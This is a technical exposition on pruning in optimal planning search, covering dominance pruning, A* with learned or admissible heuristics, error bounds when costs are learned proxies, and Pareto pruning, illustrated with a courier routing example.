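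The parts still share actions, so the program has to account for that. Suppose a package must go to location B. If it is in the truck, the driver can unload it at B. If it is already at B, the matching move is to do nothing. The program accepts this match only if doing nothing is at least as good as unloading for every other part, which is true here because unloading doesn't move the truck. It concludes that the best place for a package is its destination, the next best is the truck, and the worst is anywhere else. The planner can then discard any state in which the driver has unloaded a package at an irrelevant location.

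Torralba and Hoffmann ran A\* on 1,271 competition problems, with 30 minutes for each. Without a heuristic, it solved 605 problems. Ordinary simulation, which requires the same action on both sides, raised this to 621, and allowing substitutes such as doing nothing raised it to 662. The gain was smaller with LM-cut, a strong admissible heuristic. Dominance pruning raised the number solved from 833 to 853, while pruning with stubborn sets raised it to 871. Because the comparisons take time, the planner normally stops making them if they have pruned nothing after 1,000 expanded states. Without this cutoff, the gain of 57 problems in the search without a heuristic fell to 19.

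### Measuring how much better a state is

Torralba (2017), in *From Qualitative to Quantitative Dominance Pruning for Optimal Planning*, replaces the yes-or-no relation with a number D(s, t) that satisfies

D(s, t) ≤ h\*(s) − h\*(t).

If D(s, t) is 3, t is at least 3 units of cost closer to the goal than s, and if it is −3, t is at most 3 units further away. The planner can discard s if g(t) − g(s) ≤ D(s, t), so t may have cost more to reach if it is closer to the goal by at least the difference. If D(s, t) is negative, the inequality must be strict, again because of zero-cost actions.

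Suppose the truck can be at A or B, the package starts at A, and every action costs 1. Having the package in the truck rather than at A is worth +1, and having the truck in the other place is worth −1 at worst. These values sum to 0, so a state with the truck at A and the package loaded dominates one with the truck at B and the package still at A. The yes-or-no version finds no dominance between states with different truck positions.

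The planner can also use these numbers for what Torralba calls action selection. If an action of cost c leads from s to a state s′ with D(s, s′) ≥ c, that action begins an optimal plan from s, and the planner can ignore every other action there. Loading the package costs 1 and reduces the remaining cost to the goal by 1, so the planner loads it whenever it can.

On 1,612 competition problems, the results were as follows:

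| Pruning | Solved without a heuristic | Solved with LM-cut |
|---|---|---|
| None | 610 | 835 |
| Stubborn sets | 613 | 881 |
| Yes-or-no dominance | 671 | 856 |
| Action selection, plus numerical comparison with the parent state | 738 | 896 |

The method in the last row compares each state only with its parent, the state it was generated from. Comparing each state numerically with all earlier states removed more states, but the extra computing time cancelled the benefit. In Logistics, a family of transport problems, yes-or-no dominance reduced the number of states that A\* with LM-cut expanded by a factor of 1.4. The method in the last row reduced it by a factor of 30, and the full comparison with action selection by a factor of 84. Even the yes-or-no comparison, which is faster to compute, can take too long. In a family called Tidybot, it reduced the number of problems solved without a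 heuristic from 16 to 1.

### Sound and approximate checks

The checks described so far are sound, meaning they may miss a case of dominance but never report a false one. Approximate checks are faster but not sound. In *Spatiotemporal and Multi-Robot Motion Planning on Graphs of Space-Time Convex Sets*, Tang, Mao and colleagues (2026) compare both kinds of check for a robot avoiding moving obstacles. They divide the free space and time into regions and search over sequences of regions.

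When two partial plans end in the same region, the one that arrives later may still be better, because the planner recalculates the whole path each time it adds a region, and the best entry point may change. The sound check discards the new partial plan only if the older one can reach, within the speed limit, every place and time at which the new one might enter the region. The older plan can then take over any continuation of the new one. One approximate check tests only the currently stored entry point, and another compares the two plans' arrival times at a single sampled position.

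| Dominance check | Optimal plan guaranteed | Solved, of 150 | Median time | Median partial plans expanded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | 86 | – | – |
| Sound | yes | 126 | 6.3 s | 960 |
| Stored entry point only | no | 150 | 0.77 s | 147 |
| One sampled position | no | 132 | 0.63 s | 107 |

Each run had a limit of ten minutes, and the medians cover the 77 problems that all four versions solved. Checking only the stored entry point was about eight times as fast as the sound check, but it can discard every way to the goal. The planner then falls back on the plan from a quick preliminary search, if there is one. Tang and colleagues found that both approximate checks sometimes raised the plan's cost, the sampled position more often and usually by more. In a further test, they also multiplied the heuristic by eight for speed. The average cost was then 9.8% above that of the best known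 plans with the stored entry point and 19.7% above it with the sampled position, though the inflated heuristic may account for some of this excess.

An approximate rule can still guarantee a plan close to the best one. *Dispersive Forward Tree Search for Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that divides the states into grid cells and keeps one partial plan per occupied cell at each depth. States in the same cell can differ, so the method may discard the better plan. But it requires costs to have a structure that limits the effect of these small differences, which ensures that the remaining plans include a near-optimal one. The number of partial plans grows only polynomially with the length of the plan.

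### Dominance under a learned cost

A dominance check is sound only for the costs it compares. If the courier firm compares its five routes on both minutes and breakages, B dominates C, which takes equally long but breaks two parcels. B also dominates D and E, which are slower and break no fewer. A is faster than B but breaks three parcels, so neither dominates the other. The rule keeps A and B, so the optimum, B, survives even if no one has specified how many minutes a broken parcel is worth. If the learned cost includes only minutes, A dominates the other four routes, and the rule discards B.

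The more attributes the planner compares, the fewer plans it prunes. Suppose it compares 1,000 routes by minutes and breakages, with no ties and no relation between the two orders. If it sorts the routes from fastest to slowest, the k-th route survives only if it has the fewest breakages of the first k, which has a probability of 1/k. On average, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1000 ≈ 7.5 routes survive. With a third unrelated attribute, the average rises to about 29.

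Some planners deliberately ignore an attribute when comparing states. Hoffmann (2003), in *The Metric-FF Planning System*, describes a check that ignores any quantity that doesn't affect whether a plan reaches the goal, such as the execution time so far. Otherwise, the planner could search forever through states that differ only in elapsed time. Hoffmann proves that any sequence of actions that reaches the goal from the discarded state also reaches it from the retained one. The check therefore preserves a solution if there is one, but it may discard the state with the shorter execution time, which can lead to a worse plan if the user cares about time.

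A learned model can also write the comparison itself. In *CRAFT* (Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026), a language model turns a plain-English routing request into code that compares two states, and a conventional search uses this code on a real road network. For an electric car that has to stop at a park and a restaurant, the comparison must take the battery level into account. If the code omits the battery, a short route that leaves it almost empty will appear to dominate a slightly longer one that includes a charging stop. The system answered up to 93% of the queries in the main benchmark correctly and returned the best route for up to 88%, while the strongest alternative answered at most 42% correctly.

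One form of dominance pruning remains valid for any true objective that adds up a fixed, non-negative cost per action, whether or not the learned cost resembles that objective. In this form, the planner compares each state only with its parent, and a matching move may only copy an action or leave it out. The plan that replaces a discarded one therefore has the same actions with some removed, so it costs no more. Discarding states with needlessly unloaded packages is an example. The argument fails if the true cost of driving depends on the load, because unloading a package makes the van lighter. It also doesn't cover Torralba's numerical comparisons, since the values of D depend on the action costs.

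### A margin for the proxy's error

If dominance depends on the learned cost, the planner can allow for its errors with a margin. Let c(x) be the true cost of a complete plan x and ĉ(x) its learned cost, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. The planner discards x in favour of y only if the gap ĉ(x) − ĉ(y) is at least 2e. Then

c(y) ≤ ĉ(y) + e ≤ ĉ(x) − 2e + e = ĉ(x) − e ≤ c(x),

so y really is at least as good. If the planner discards x as soon as ĉ(y) ≤ ĉ(x), the same steps give c(y) ≤ c(x) + 2e, so the loss is at most 2e. With a margin m between 0 and 2e, the loss is at most 2e − m.

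In the courier example, the learned cost is too low by 12 minutes for A, 8 for C and 4 for E, and correct for B and D. Adding the same number to every learned cost doesn't change any comparison, so the firm can add 6 to each, which leaves no route off by more than 6. The safe margin is then 12, but the learned costs differ by at most 8, so the planner can't remove any route. Without a margin, the loss could be as high as 12. Here it is 10, the difference between A's true cost of 22 and B's 12.

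The margin becomes useful when errors are small compared with the gaps between the routes' learned costs. Suppose better packaging limits breakages to one parcel per route, so that A, C and E now break one each. The errors then range from 0 to 4, and the safe margin falls to 4. The planner can now use route A, at 10 minutes, to remove D and E, at 15 and 18, but not B and C, both at 12. A check of the remaining routes against the true goal then picks B. If the planner also uses the learned cost to make the final choice, it returns A with or without the margin. A's true cost is now 14, which is within the limit of 2e = 4 above the optimum.

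Pruning partial plans requires a bound on how much more the best plan through s costs than the best plan through t, and Torralba's D provides one where a yes-or-no relation doesn't give the size of the gap. If D and both path costs are computed from the learned action costs, the gap is at least D(s, t) + g(s) − g(t), and the planner can discard s when this sum reaches 2e. The proof is the same as for complete plans, because if every plan's cost is off by at most e, so is the cost of the best plan through a given state.

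A margin of 2e assumes that the proxy overestimates one plan and underestimates the other. Often the two plans share an error. If both routes cross a bridge where the model underestimates the delay by five minutes, that error cancels out, and the margin only has to cover errors on the parts where the routes differ. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) uses a similar effect for planning when the effects of actions are uncertain. One test rules out an action if its value is below the lowest value that its starting state could have under any possible setting of the unknown parameters. Another compares two actions under the same setting, and the paper gives an example in which only the second test works.

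### Errors that add up over stages

The limit of 2e applies when the planner compares finished plans whose scores don't change. If the planner removes x in favor of y, and later removes y in favor of z, then z scores at least as well as x, so its true cost is at most 2e higher than x's. Searches over partial plans usually calculate new scores at every stage, so the losses from each stage can add up.

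Let V(p) be the true total cost of the best plan that begins with the partial plan p, and suppose that each score is within e of V(p). At the start of a stage, the best partial plan that the planner still holds has V = v, and at least one of its extensions also has V = v. If the planner discards that extension because another one scores at least as well, the one it keeps may have V as high as v + 2e. The next stage can add another 2e, so the total loss over T stages can reach 2eT.

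The loss can reach this limit. Suppose a courier's planner chooses between two extensions at each of ten stages, and one extension is actually 2 minutes slower than the other. The proxy underestimates the slower one by 1 minute and overestimates the faster one by 1 minute, so they tie, and the planner keeps the slower one. After ten stages, the route takes 20 minutes longer than the best one, although no score was off by more than a minute. The decline is visible in the scores, since the surviving partial plan scores 18 minutes worse at the tenth stage than at the first, but by then the planner has deleted the alternatives.

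A margin of 2e at every stage prevents this for any number of stages, because each stage then keeps a partial plan with V = v. With a smaller margin m, the loss is at most T(2e − m). The number of partial plans may grow quickly under the full margin, since the planner has to keep every one that scores within 2e of the best.

### Why a uniform error bound is rarely available

The margin rule requires an error bound that holds for every plan the search might compare, and training doesn't supply one. Training reduces the average error on a set of examples, which can be small even when the error on one example is large. If the average error on 1,000 routes is 0.1 minutes, a single route could still be off by 100 minutes.

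Testing on new examples helps only partly. If 3,000 randomly chosen routes show no error above e, the firm can be 95% confident that at most about one route in 1,000 has a larger error. But ten stops give 3.6 million routes, so about 3,600 of them could still exceed e. A single route whose time the model underestimates by 100 minutes will remove every competing route, including the best one. A search is also more likely than a random sample to find such a route, because it favors short predicted times.

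Knowing that costs change gradually would let the firm draw conclusions about untested plans from tested ones nearby. But for a model with ten inputs, testing every combination of ten values each takes ten billion tests. The firm would also have to know how quickly the true cost can change, which is difficult if it trained a model because it couldn't write that cost down. Gradual change also can't be assumed for reasoning chains, since changing one digit can make a correct mathematical argument wrong.

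Bounds are easier to get from knowledge of what the proxy leaves out. The margin of 4 in the packaging example comes from a physical limit on breakages, not from the delivery records, but it still depends on the model predicting the minutes correctly.

The rule is also of little use for reasoning chains if the true value of a partial chain is either 1 or 0, as in Cinquin and colleagues' definition. If e is below 0.5, every chain that can still succeed scores above 0.5 and every other chain scores below it, so the search could discard everything below 0.5 without the rule. If e is above 0.5, the rule never removes anything, because the required margin is more than 1 and two scores between 0 and 1 can't differ by that much. A single chain can make e that large. If the model finds a chain's correct ending only once in a hundred tries, a verifier that reproduces the training label scores the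 chain 0.01 when its true value is 1, an error of 0.99.

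## Removing plans by a bound on their final cost

Dominance pruning compares two partial plans, but a planner can also compare a partial plan with a finished one. If a courier already has a 12-minute route, and another route will take at least 14 minutes however it continues, the planner can drop the second route. This is safe as long as the estimate of the final time is never too high. A learned estimate may be too high, but if the planner knows the true cost of each action, the resulting loss can't exceed the largest overestimate along an optimal path. If the action costs are also learned, their errors can add up over the whole plan.

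### Branch-and-bound

For a partial plan that ends in state s, let g(s) be its cost so far and h(s) the heuristic's estimate of the remaining cost. The sum f(s) = g(s) + h(s) estimates the cost of the best complete plan that begins this way. Branch-and-bound remembers the cost U of the best complete plan found so far and discards every partial plan with f(s) ≥ U. (Alpha-beta search applies a similar idea to two-player games.)

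Suppose the courier drives from a depot to a hospital on one-way roads. The depot has roads to four places:

| Place | Minutes from depot by direct road | True remaining minutes (h\*) | Estimate (h) | f by direct road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 2 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Market | 7 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Station | 4 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Park | 8 | 7 | 6 | 14 |

The market, the station and the park each have a road to the hospital. The bridge leads only to the market, which is 2 minutes further on. The fastest route therefore goes over the bridge and through the market, and takes 2 + 2 + 6 = 10 minutes.

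If the planner tries the station first, it finds a 12-minute route. It then discards the park, where f is 14, without looking at the road from there to the hospital. The planner follows the direct road to the market because its f is 10, but the complete route takes 13 minutes, so the 12-minute route remains the best. Finally, it tries the bridge and finds the 10-minute route.

To see why an admissible heuristic preserves the optimum, let C\* be the cost of an optimal plan and p a state that this plan passes through. Since h(p) ≤ h\*(p),

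f(p) = g(p) + h(p) ≤ g(p) + h\*(p) = C\*.

The planner discards this beginning only if U ≤ f(p). But then U ≤ C\*, so it already has an optimal plan.

This proof doesn't depend on the order in which the planner explores the states. Engineers can therefore use a learned heuristic to decide what to explore first and an admissible one to decide what to discard. Errors in the learned heuristic then slow the search but can't remove the optimum. With a good order, the planner would try the bridge first, find the 10-minute route, and discard the other three places at once.

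### A\* with an admissible heuristic

A\* keeps a list of states that it has reached but not yet explored, and always explores the one with the lowest f next. On the courier's map, it begins with the bridge. From there it finds a faster route to the market, 4 minutes instead of 7, which lowers the market's f from 10 to 7. It explores the market next and finds a 10-minute route to the hospital. The search ends when the hospital has the lowest f on the list, which it now does because the station's f is 11 and the park's is 14. A\* never explores either of them.

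The proof relies on a property of the list that Futuhi and Sturtevant (2025), in *Learning Admissible Heuristics for A\**, derive from a lemma in the original 1968 paper on A\*. Until A\* returns a plan, the list contains a state v from any given optimal path, and the stored g(v) is the lowest possible cost of reaching v. This v is the first state on the path that A\* has not yet explored at its lowest cost. A\* has explored the state before v at its lowest cost, and in doing so it found the cheapest way to v and put v on the list.

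This requires A\* to reopen states. If it finds a lower-cost path to v after exploring v, it must put v back on the list of states to explore.

Now suppose A\* returns a plan of cost C. It chose the goal, where f is C, although v was also on the list, so

C ≤ g(v) + h(v) ≤ g(v) + h\*(v) = C\*.

The plan is therefore optimal.

### What an overestimate can cost

With a learned heuristic, the second inequality may fail, but the first one still holds. Since g(v) = C\* − h\*(v), it gives C ≤ C\* + h(v) − h\*(v). Nobody knows in advance which state on the optimal path will be v, so the guarantee has to allow for the worst one:

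C − C\* ≤ the maximum of h(v) − h\*(v) over the states v on an optimal path.

This is Futuhi and Sturtevant's bound for A\* with reopening. Admissibility is the special case in which the right-hand side is zero. If there are several optimal paths, the bound holds for each of them, so the path with the smallest maximum gives the tightest bound. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (Shah, Zhan and colleagues, 2020) gives a coarser bound for both A\* and branch-and-bound: if the heuristic never overestimates by more than ε, the solution found is at most ε worse than optimal.

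Suppose a learned heuristic estimates 12 minutes from the bridge, which is 4 too many, and 100 minutes from the station, which is 92 too many. The other estimates stay the same. The f values are now 10 for the market, 14 for the bridge and the park, and 104 for the station. A\* explores the market, reaches the hospital after 13 minutes and stops, because every other place on the list has an f value of at least 14. This plan takes 3 minutes longer than the optimal one, which is within the bound of 4 minutes.

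The error of 92 minutes doesn't enter the bound, because the station is not on the optimal path. It still affects the result, because with a correct estimate for the station, A\* would have explored it at an f of 12 and returned the 12-minute route. Errors off the optimal path can therefore change which plan A\* returns and how long the search takes, but they can't make the loss exceed 4 minutes.

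The bound depends on A\* reopening places it has already explored. Suppose the estimate for the bridge is 9, which is 1 minute too high, and the estimate for the station is still 100. A\* explores the market first, by the direct road, and then the bridge, where it finds a faster way to the market. If it reopens the market, it returns the 10-minute route. If it doesn't, it returns the 13-minute route, which is 3 minutes longer even though the estimate was only 1 minute too high.

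For A\* without reopening, Futuhi and Sturtevant cite an older bound by Valenzano, Sturtevant and Schaeffer, which adds up the heuristic's inconsistencies along the optimal path. A step is inconsistent if the estimate falls by more than the time the step takes. The step from the bridge to the market takes 2 minutes, but the estimate falls by 6, so the inconsistency is 4. The last step has none, so this bound allows a loss of up to 4 minutes.

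In the previous section, errors could add up over stages because the planner deleted the alternatives. A\* only postpones them, so a state whose estimate is too high stays on the list and can still be expanded if the other plans turn out to have high costs. Only overestimates matter for the bound because the costs of finished plans are exact. If every action costs 1, the loss is a whole number, so it must be zero when all overestimates on an optimal path are below 1.

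### Training a network not to overestimate

Standard training penalizes overestimates and underestimates equally, so it gives no reason to expect admissibility. In *On Using Admissible Bounds for Learning Forward Search Heuristics*, Núñez-Molina, Asai and colleagues (2023) argue that a network trained this way to imitate an admissible heuristic becomes a noisy copy of it and loses admissibility. They instead use the admissible heuristic as a lower limit on the network's predictions. This led to faster training and better heuristics, but a lower limit doesn't prevent overestimates.

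Futuhi and Sturtevant change the penalty. They work with the Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions, and pattern databases, which are tables of exact distances for a simplified version of a puzzle. One such table covers only the eight corner pieces, which have 88,179,840 positions. Solving the corners never takes more moves than solving the whole cube, so the distance in the table is an admissible heuristic. They train a network to reproduce the table in much less memory.

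For each position, the network assigns a probability p_k to each possible distance k, and the most probable distance becomes the estimate. If the table's value is d, the "cross-entropy admissibility" loss for that position is

−log( Σ (k/d)^β · p_k ) − η log p_d,

where the sum runs over k = 1, …, d. The first term is small if most of the probability lies on distances that are not too high. The exponent β controls how strongly it discourages low estimates, and η is a small weight on the usual cross-entropy loss, which rewards only the exact value.

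Suppose d = 8 and the network gives 8 a probability of 60%. The usual loss is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51 whether the other 40% lies on 7 or on 9. With β = 1, the new first term is also 0.51 if the 40% lies on 9, but only −log(0.6 + 0.4 × 7/8) ≈ 0.05 if it lies on 7.

The table compares networks trained with each of the two losses. It also includes a conventional compressed database of about the same size, which stores only the lowest value in each group of entries, so it never overestimates. A higher average estimate gives the search more guidance.

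| Pattern database | Average in full table | Average, compressed table | Average, usual loss | Average, new loss | Overestimates per million, usual loss | Overestimates per million, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 corners | 8.76 | 6.84 | 8.76 | 8.76 | 2,000 | 0.3 |
| 7 edges | 8.51 | 6.83 | 8.44 | 7.45 | 14,000 | 20 |
| 6 edges | 7.65 | 6.68 | 7.46 | 6.92 | 90,000 | 90 |

The corner network is 1.89 megabytes instead of 44, and searching with it generated fewer than half as many states as searching with the compressed table. On the edge databases, the new loss lowers the average estimate somewhat in exchange for safety but still does better than compression.

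Futuhi and Sturtevant summarize the overestimation rates as about one in a million, but the rate for six edges is 90 times as high. The summary does fit the corner network and a fourth network, which learned the difference between two tables and reached 3 per million. They also describe the corner heuristic as fully admissible, although at 0.3 per million it overestimates about 26 positions. These rates count estimates above the table's value, which is often below the true distance, so some of these estimates may be harmless. Because the table lists every position, engineers could also find all the overestimates and store the correct values separately, and this exhaustive check would make the combined heuristic admissible.

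### How many training problems are enough

Most applications have no complete table, so engineers must infer from a sample how the heuristic will perform on new problems. *Sample Complexity of Learning Heuristic Functions for Greedy-Best-First and A\* Search* (Sakaue and Oki, 2022) studies how many sample problems this takes. Its guarantee covers any way of choosing the heuristic, including one that overfits the sample.

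The number depends on how many different patterns of behavior the heuristics can produce, which they measure by the pseudo-dimension. For a graph with n states, they show that the pseudo-dimension for A\* is at most of order n² log n, or n log n if the costs are whole numbers of moderate size. The pseudo-dimension is also at least of order n, so any general bound on the number must grow with the size of the graph.

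Futuhi and Sturtevant reduce the order to m log n for heuristics trained on a pattern database with m entries, provided that all actions cost the same. For neural networks, they derive a bound that depends mainly on the network's depth and number of weights. They also apply the theory to the overestimate bound. With probability 1 − δ, the average excess cost on new problems is at most

(average over N training problems of the largest overestimate on an optimal path) + a term of order H · √((n + log(1/δ)) / N),

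where H is an upper limit on the overestimate, and the order leaves out logarithmic factors. In an experiment with the corner database, the gap between training and new problems shrank roughly as this formula predicts.

These results are too weak to certify a heuristic for a large puzzle. Halving the second term takes four times as many training problems. Even with the 88 million corner positions in place of n, a limit of H = 10 and a tolerance of one move require about 10² × 88 million, or 8.8 billion, training problems, ignoring constants and logarithms. Checking every table entry would take about a hundredth of the work. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a few plans could still be far too long.

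### Admissible on the validation set

A more practical approach is to measure the largest overestimate on a validation set, a sample of states kept out of training, and subtract it from every estimate. Sahay (2026), in *Learning Empirically Admissible Neural Heuristics for Combinatorial Search*, combines this correction with two precautions during training. The network learns from targets that are slightly too low, and the loss multiplies the penalty for estimates above the target by 100. The final heuristic is

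max( h₀(s), h(s) − δ ),

where h₀ is a simple admissible heuristic, h the network's estimate and δ the largest overestimate on 10,000 validation states.

If δ were at least as large as the worst overestimate on any state, the result would be admissible. A sample can't establish this, just as 3,000 test routes couldn't rule out a large error for the courier firm. Even if 10,000 states sampled uniformly at random show no overestimate, about 0.03% of all states could still have one. That could be about 54 of the 8-puzzle's 181,440 solvable positions, or about 10¹⁶ positions of the full Rubik's Cube.

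Sahay's experiment with Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a light switches it and its neighbors, shows that testing a sample of states can be misleading. A network trained with the standard squared-error loss had no overestimates on the sampled states, but when Sahay checked all 512 positions of the 3×3 version, the network overestimated 69 of them (13.48%). Random scrambles reach some positions more often than others, but 10,000 of them should cover most of the 512, so the two tests may have used different trained networks. The network trained with the asymmetric loss overestimated none of the 512 positions, which proves that it is admissible for the 3×3 puzzle.

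The validation step can also miss overestimates. Sahay creates each validation state by scrambling a solved puzzle with d random moves and measures the overestimate as h(s) − d, but moves can cancel out, so d can exceed the true distance to the solution. If the puzzle is 6 moves from the solution after 10 random moves and the network estimates 9, the true overestimate is 3, but the comparison with 10 shows none. Sahay calls the resulting δ conservative, but this error can only make it too small. On Lights Out and the 2×2 Rubik's Cube, the heuristic gave the same results with and without the correction, so δ was apparently zero.

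The study reports that A\* with the corrected heuristic returned optimal solutions in all its tests, but for the 2×2 cube the study lacked the exact distances needed to check this fully. The reported reduction in explored states for the 8-puzzle is also inconsistent, at 1.9% in the abstract and 21.1% in the main results. This is a small preprint by a single author, and its results need replication.

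A\* still returned optimal solutions when the squared-error network overestimated 34% of the 8-puzzle states in the test, which fits the overestimate bound well. The share of overestimated states is therefore a poor measure of the loss in solution quality. That loss depends on how large the overestimates are and whether they lie on every optimal path.

### Contrastive heuristics

A\* can still find an optimal plan when its heuristic overestimates costs on some paths, as long as it doesn't do so along one optimal path. Tollund, Larsen and Torralba (2025) use this deliberately in *What Makes You Special?*, where contrastive heuristics estimate a state's remaining cost relative to other states the search has already reached.

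Suppose the search has reached two states, s and t, at the same cost. They are identical except that the truck has 70 units of fuel in s and 50 in t. Each drive costs 1 and uses one unit of fuel, and the best plan from either state costs 4. Any plan from s with at most 50 drives also works from t, so the search needs s only for plans with at least 51 drives. The heuristic can therefore give s a value of 51, although its true remaining cost is 4. The search then postpones s until it has ruled out all lower-cost plans.

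Dominance pruning can't discard s here, because s has more fuel than t and might allow plans that t doesn't. Tollund and colleagues instead use a program to find which plans from s are matched by a plan from t that costs no more. The heuristic then only has to cover the remaining plans from s.

Such a heuristic may overestimate a state s only if there is a better state t that it doesn't overestimate. A state t is better than s if the best complete plan through t costs less than the best one through s, or if the two plans cost the same and t is no further from the goal.

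The proof that A\* still finds an optimal plan uses the states reached so far whose best complete plan has the lowest cost and, among these, the ones closest to the goal. The condition ensures that for at least one of them, the heuristic doesn't overestimate the cost of reaching the goal. That state must still be on the list of unexplored states, because otherwise A\* would have reached its successor on the optimal plan, which is closer to the goal if every action has a positive cost, as we assume. The state's f is therefore at most C\*, and the usual argument applies.

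Recalculating every estimate whenever the search finds a new state would take too long. A\* can calculate each estimate only once, as long as comparing a state with more states never lowers its estimate. In experiments, the method found useful comparisons in many planning problems but added little to heuristics that were already strong.

The fuel example relies on a proof that t can match the plans the heuristic ignores. When a network overestimates s, there is no such proof, and the same error could also affect t.

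### Learned step costs

So far, the action costs have been exact, and the learned heuristic has only guided the search. Learning the action costs from data changes the objective itself. A\* with an admissible heuristic then returns the best plan under the learned costs.

Suppose the learned cost of each action differs from its true cost by at most e. Let π\* be a truly optimal plan with n\* steps, and π̂ the plan that the search returns, with n̂ steps. Write c for the true cost of a plan and ĉ for its learned cost. Then

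c(π̂) ≤ ĉ(π̂) + e·n̂ ≤ ĉ(π\*) + e·n̂ ≤ c(π\*) + e·n\* + e·n̂.

The middle step holds because π̂ is the best plan under the learned costs. The excess is therefore at most e(n̂ + n\*), the error per step times the combined length of the two plans. Steps in both plans can be left out of that length because their errors cancel.

The excess can reach this limit. Suppose one route has 10 road segments and another has 14, and each segment takes 3 minutes, so the routes take 30 and 42 minutes. The model overestimates each segment of the shorter route by half a minute and underestimates each segment of the longer one by half a minute. Both routes then have a learned cost of 35 minutes, and the planner may return the longer one. The excess is then 12 minutes, which equals the limit of 0.5 × (10 + 14).

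The firm knows n̂ but not n\*. It can still bound n\* if every step has a minimum true time. In this example, the returned route has 14 segments and a learned cost of 35 minutes, so its true time is at most 42 minutes. An optimal route can't take longer than that, so at a minimum of 3 minutes per segment it has at most 14 segments. The firm can therefore conclude, without knowing the optimal route, that the excess is at most 0.5 × (14 + 14) = 14 minutes.

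If the error is proportional to the cost, the bound doesn't depend on the length of the plans. If every learned cost is within 10% of the true one, the returned plan's true cost is at most 1.1/0.9 times the optimum, or about 22% more.

A search can also have both kinds of error. If the heuristic exceeds the remaining learned cost by at most ε along the best plan under the learned costs, the total excess is at most ε + e(n̂ + n\*). A better heuristic or a longer search can reduce ε, but neither affects the second term.

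Shah and colleagues describe a search with both kinds of error. It looks for short, readable programs that classify behavior, such as whether one mouse is sniffing another, and builds each program piece by piece. To estimate how good an unfinished program could become, the search fills the gaps with neural networks and trains them. A sufficiently flexible network should perform at least about as well as any code that could replace it, so its error is an optimistic estimate, though training may not find the best network.

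The cost of a finished program is a complexity penalty plus the program's error rate. The search can only estimate the error rate, using a validation set, so only the last step of each plan has an estimated cost. If no estimated error rate is off by more than e, using the estimates adds at most 2e to the cost of the chosen program, however many pieces the programs have.

### When a cost is missing

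If the learned model leaves out a cost entirely, e must be at least as large as the highest cost it can omit in a single step. If nobody can limit that cost, there is no limit on the excess either. A more useful bound compares the omitted costs of the two plans. Suppose the learned model is otherwise correct, so that c(π) = ĉ(π) + m(π), where m(π) is the cost it leaves out. Since ĉ(π̂) ≤ ĉ(π\*),

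c(π̂) − c(π\*) ≤ m(π̂) − m(π\*).

Among the five courier routes, the learned cost leaves out 12 minutes of breakages for A and nothing for B, so the bound on the excess is 12 minutes. The actual excess is 10. If branch-and-bound finds A first and uses exact estimates of the remaining minutes, it discards B immediately, because B's f is 12 and A's learned cost is 10. A better heuristic would only lead the planner to A sooner.

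If m can't be negative, the firm can bound the loss by inspecting only the plan it received. Three breakages on A mean that its true cost is at most 12 minutes above the optimum. If the returned route had broken nothing, it would have been truly optimal. The bound fails if the model also leaves out benefits. If route D let the courier collect a return parcel and save a separate 20-minute trip, D would be the best route, but inspecting A wouldn't reveal that.

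## Removing only plans that lose under every plausible objective

The bounds so far treat the learned cost as one function with an error of limited size. When engineers know which attributes matter but not how much each one counts, the planner can instead keep a set of plausible objectives. It discards a plan only if, under each objective, some remaining plan is at least as good. If the true objective is in the set, a plan that is optimal under it survives, even if nobody knows which objective is the true one.

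### A range for the cost of a breakage

Suppose the courier firm knows that a broken parcel costs v minutes but is unsure of v, which was 4 in the earlier examples. The five routes then have these costs:

| Route | Cost | v = 0 | v = 1 | v = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 + 3v | 10 | 13 | 25 |
| B | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C | 12 + 2v | 12 | 14 | 22 |
| D | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| E | 18 + v | 18 | 19 | 23 |

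B beats A when 12 < 10 + 3v, which means v > 2/3. If the firm is sure that v lies between 1 and 5, B is the best route for every possible value, and the planner can discard the other four. If the range is 0 to 5, A is best below 2/3 and B is best above it, so the planner keeps both. It can still discard C, D and E, because B never costs more than any of them.

The planner only needs to compare two routes at the lowest and highest possible values of v. The difference between their costs is linear in v, so a route that is at least as good at both ends of the range is at least as good everywhere in between. With several unknown weights, the planner compares the routes at the corners of the region of possible weights.

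This test can remove plans that the margin rule keeps, because it compares both routes at the same v. Between v = 1 and v = 5, C totals 14 to 22 minutes and E totals 19 to 23. These ranges overlap, so the margin rule would keep E. But at any given v, E's total is 6 − v minutes higher than C's, which is at least 1 minute across this range, so C dominates E.

### Pareto dominance

The firm may be unable to give a range for v, or its true cost may not be a weighted sum. For example, a client might forgive one broken parcel but cancel the contract after two. In either case, the planner can prune by Pareto dominance, where one plan dominates another if it is at least as good in every attribute and strictly better in at least one. The earlier comparison of minutes and breakages, which kept A and B, used this rule.

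*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) shows that this pruning only requires the true objective to be monotonic, meaning that improving one attribute while the others stay the same never makes a plan worse. The planner then needs to keep only the Pareto front, which is the set of plans that no other plan dominates. If several of these plans have identical attributes, it needs to keep only one of them.

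As with duplicate detection, the planner can apply the rule to partial plans that end in the same state if the attributes add up along the plan, but it has to compare the attributes separately. Suppose a plan's value is the smaller of two attributes, and higher is better. Two partial plans reach the same state with attributes (3,3) and (5,0), so their values so far are 3 and 0. Roijers and colleagues use these numbers to show that the best next action can depend on the past. If the next action adds (0,5), the totals become (3,8) and (5,5), so the second plan is now better, 5 to 3, but duplicate detection based on the combined value would already have deleted it.

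### Plans that lose only jointly

Pairwise comparison can miss plans that are never the best choice. Consider three plans with these values under two possible objectives, where higher is better:

| Plan | Value under objective 1 | Value under objective 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 |
| Q | 0 | 10 |
| R | 4 | 4 |

Suppose plan P scores 10 under objective 1 and 0 under objective 2, plan Q scores the reverse, and plan R scores 4 under both. Neither P nor Q dominates R, because each scores lower than R under one objective. But if the planner assigns probability w to objective 1 and 1 − w to objective 2, the expected values are 10w for P, 10(1 − w) for Q, and 4 for R. For any w, at least one of P and Q is worth 5 or more, so a planner that maximises expected value can safely discard R.

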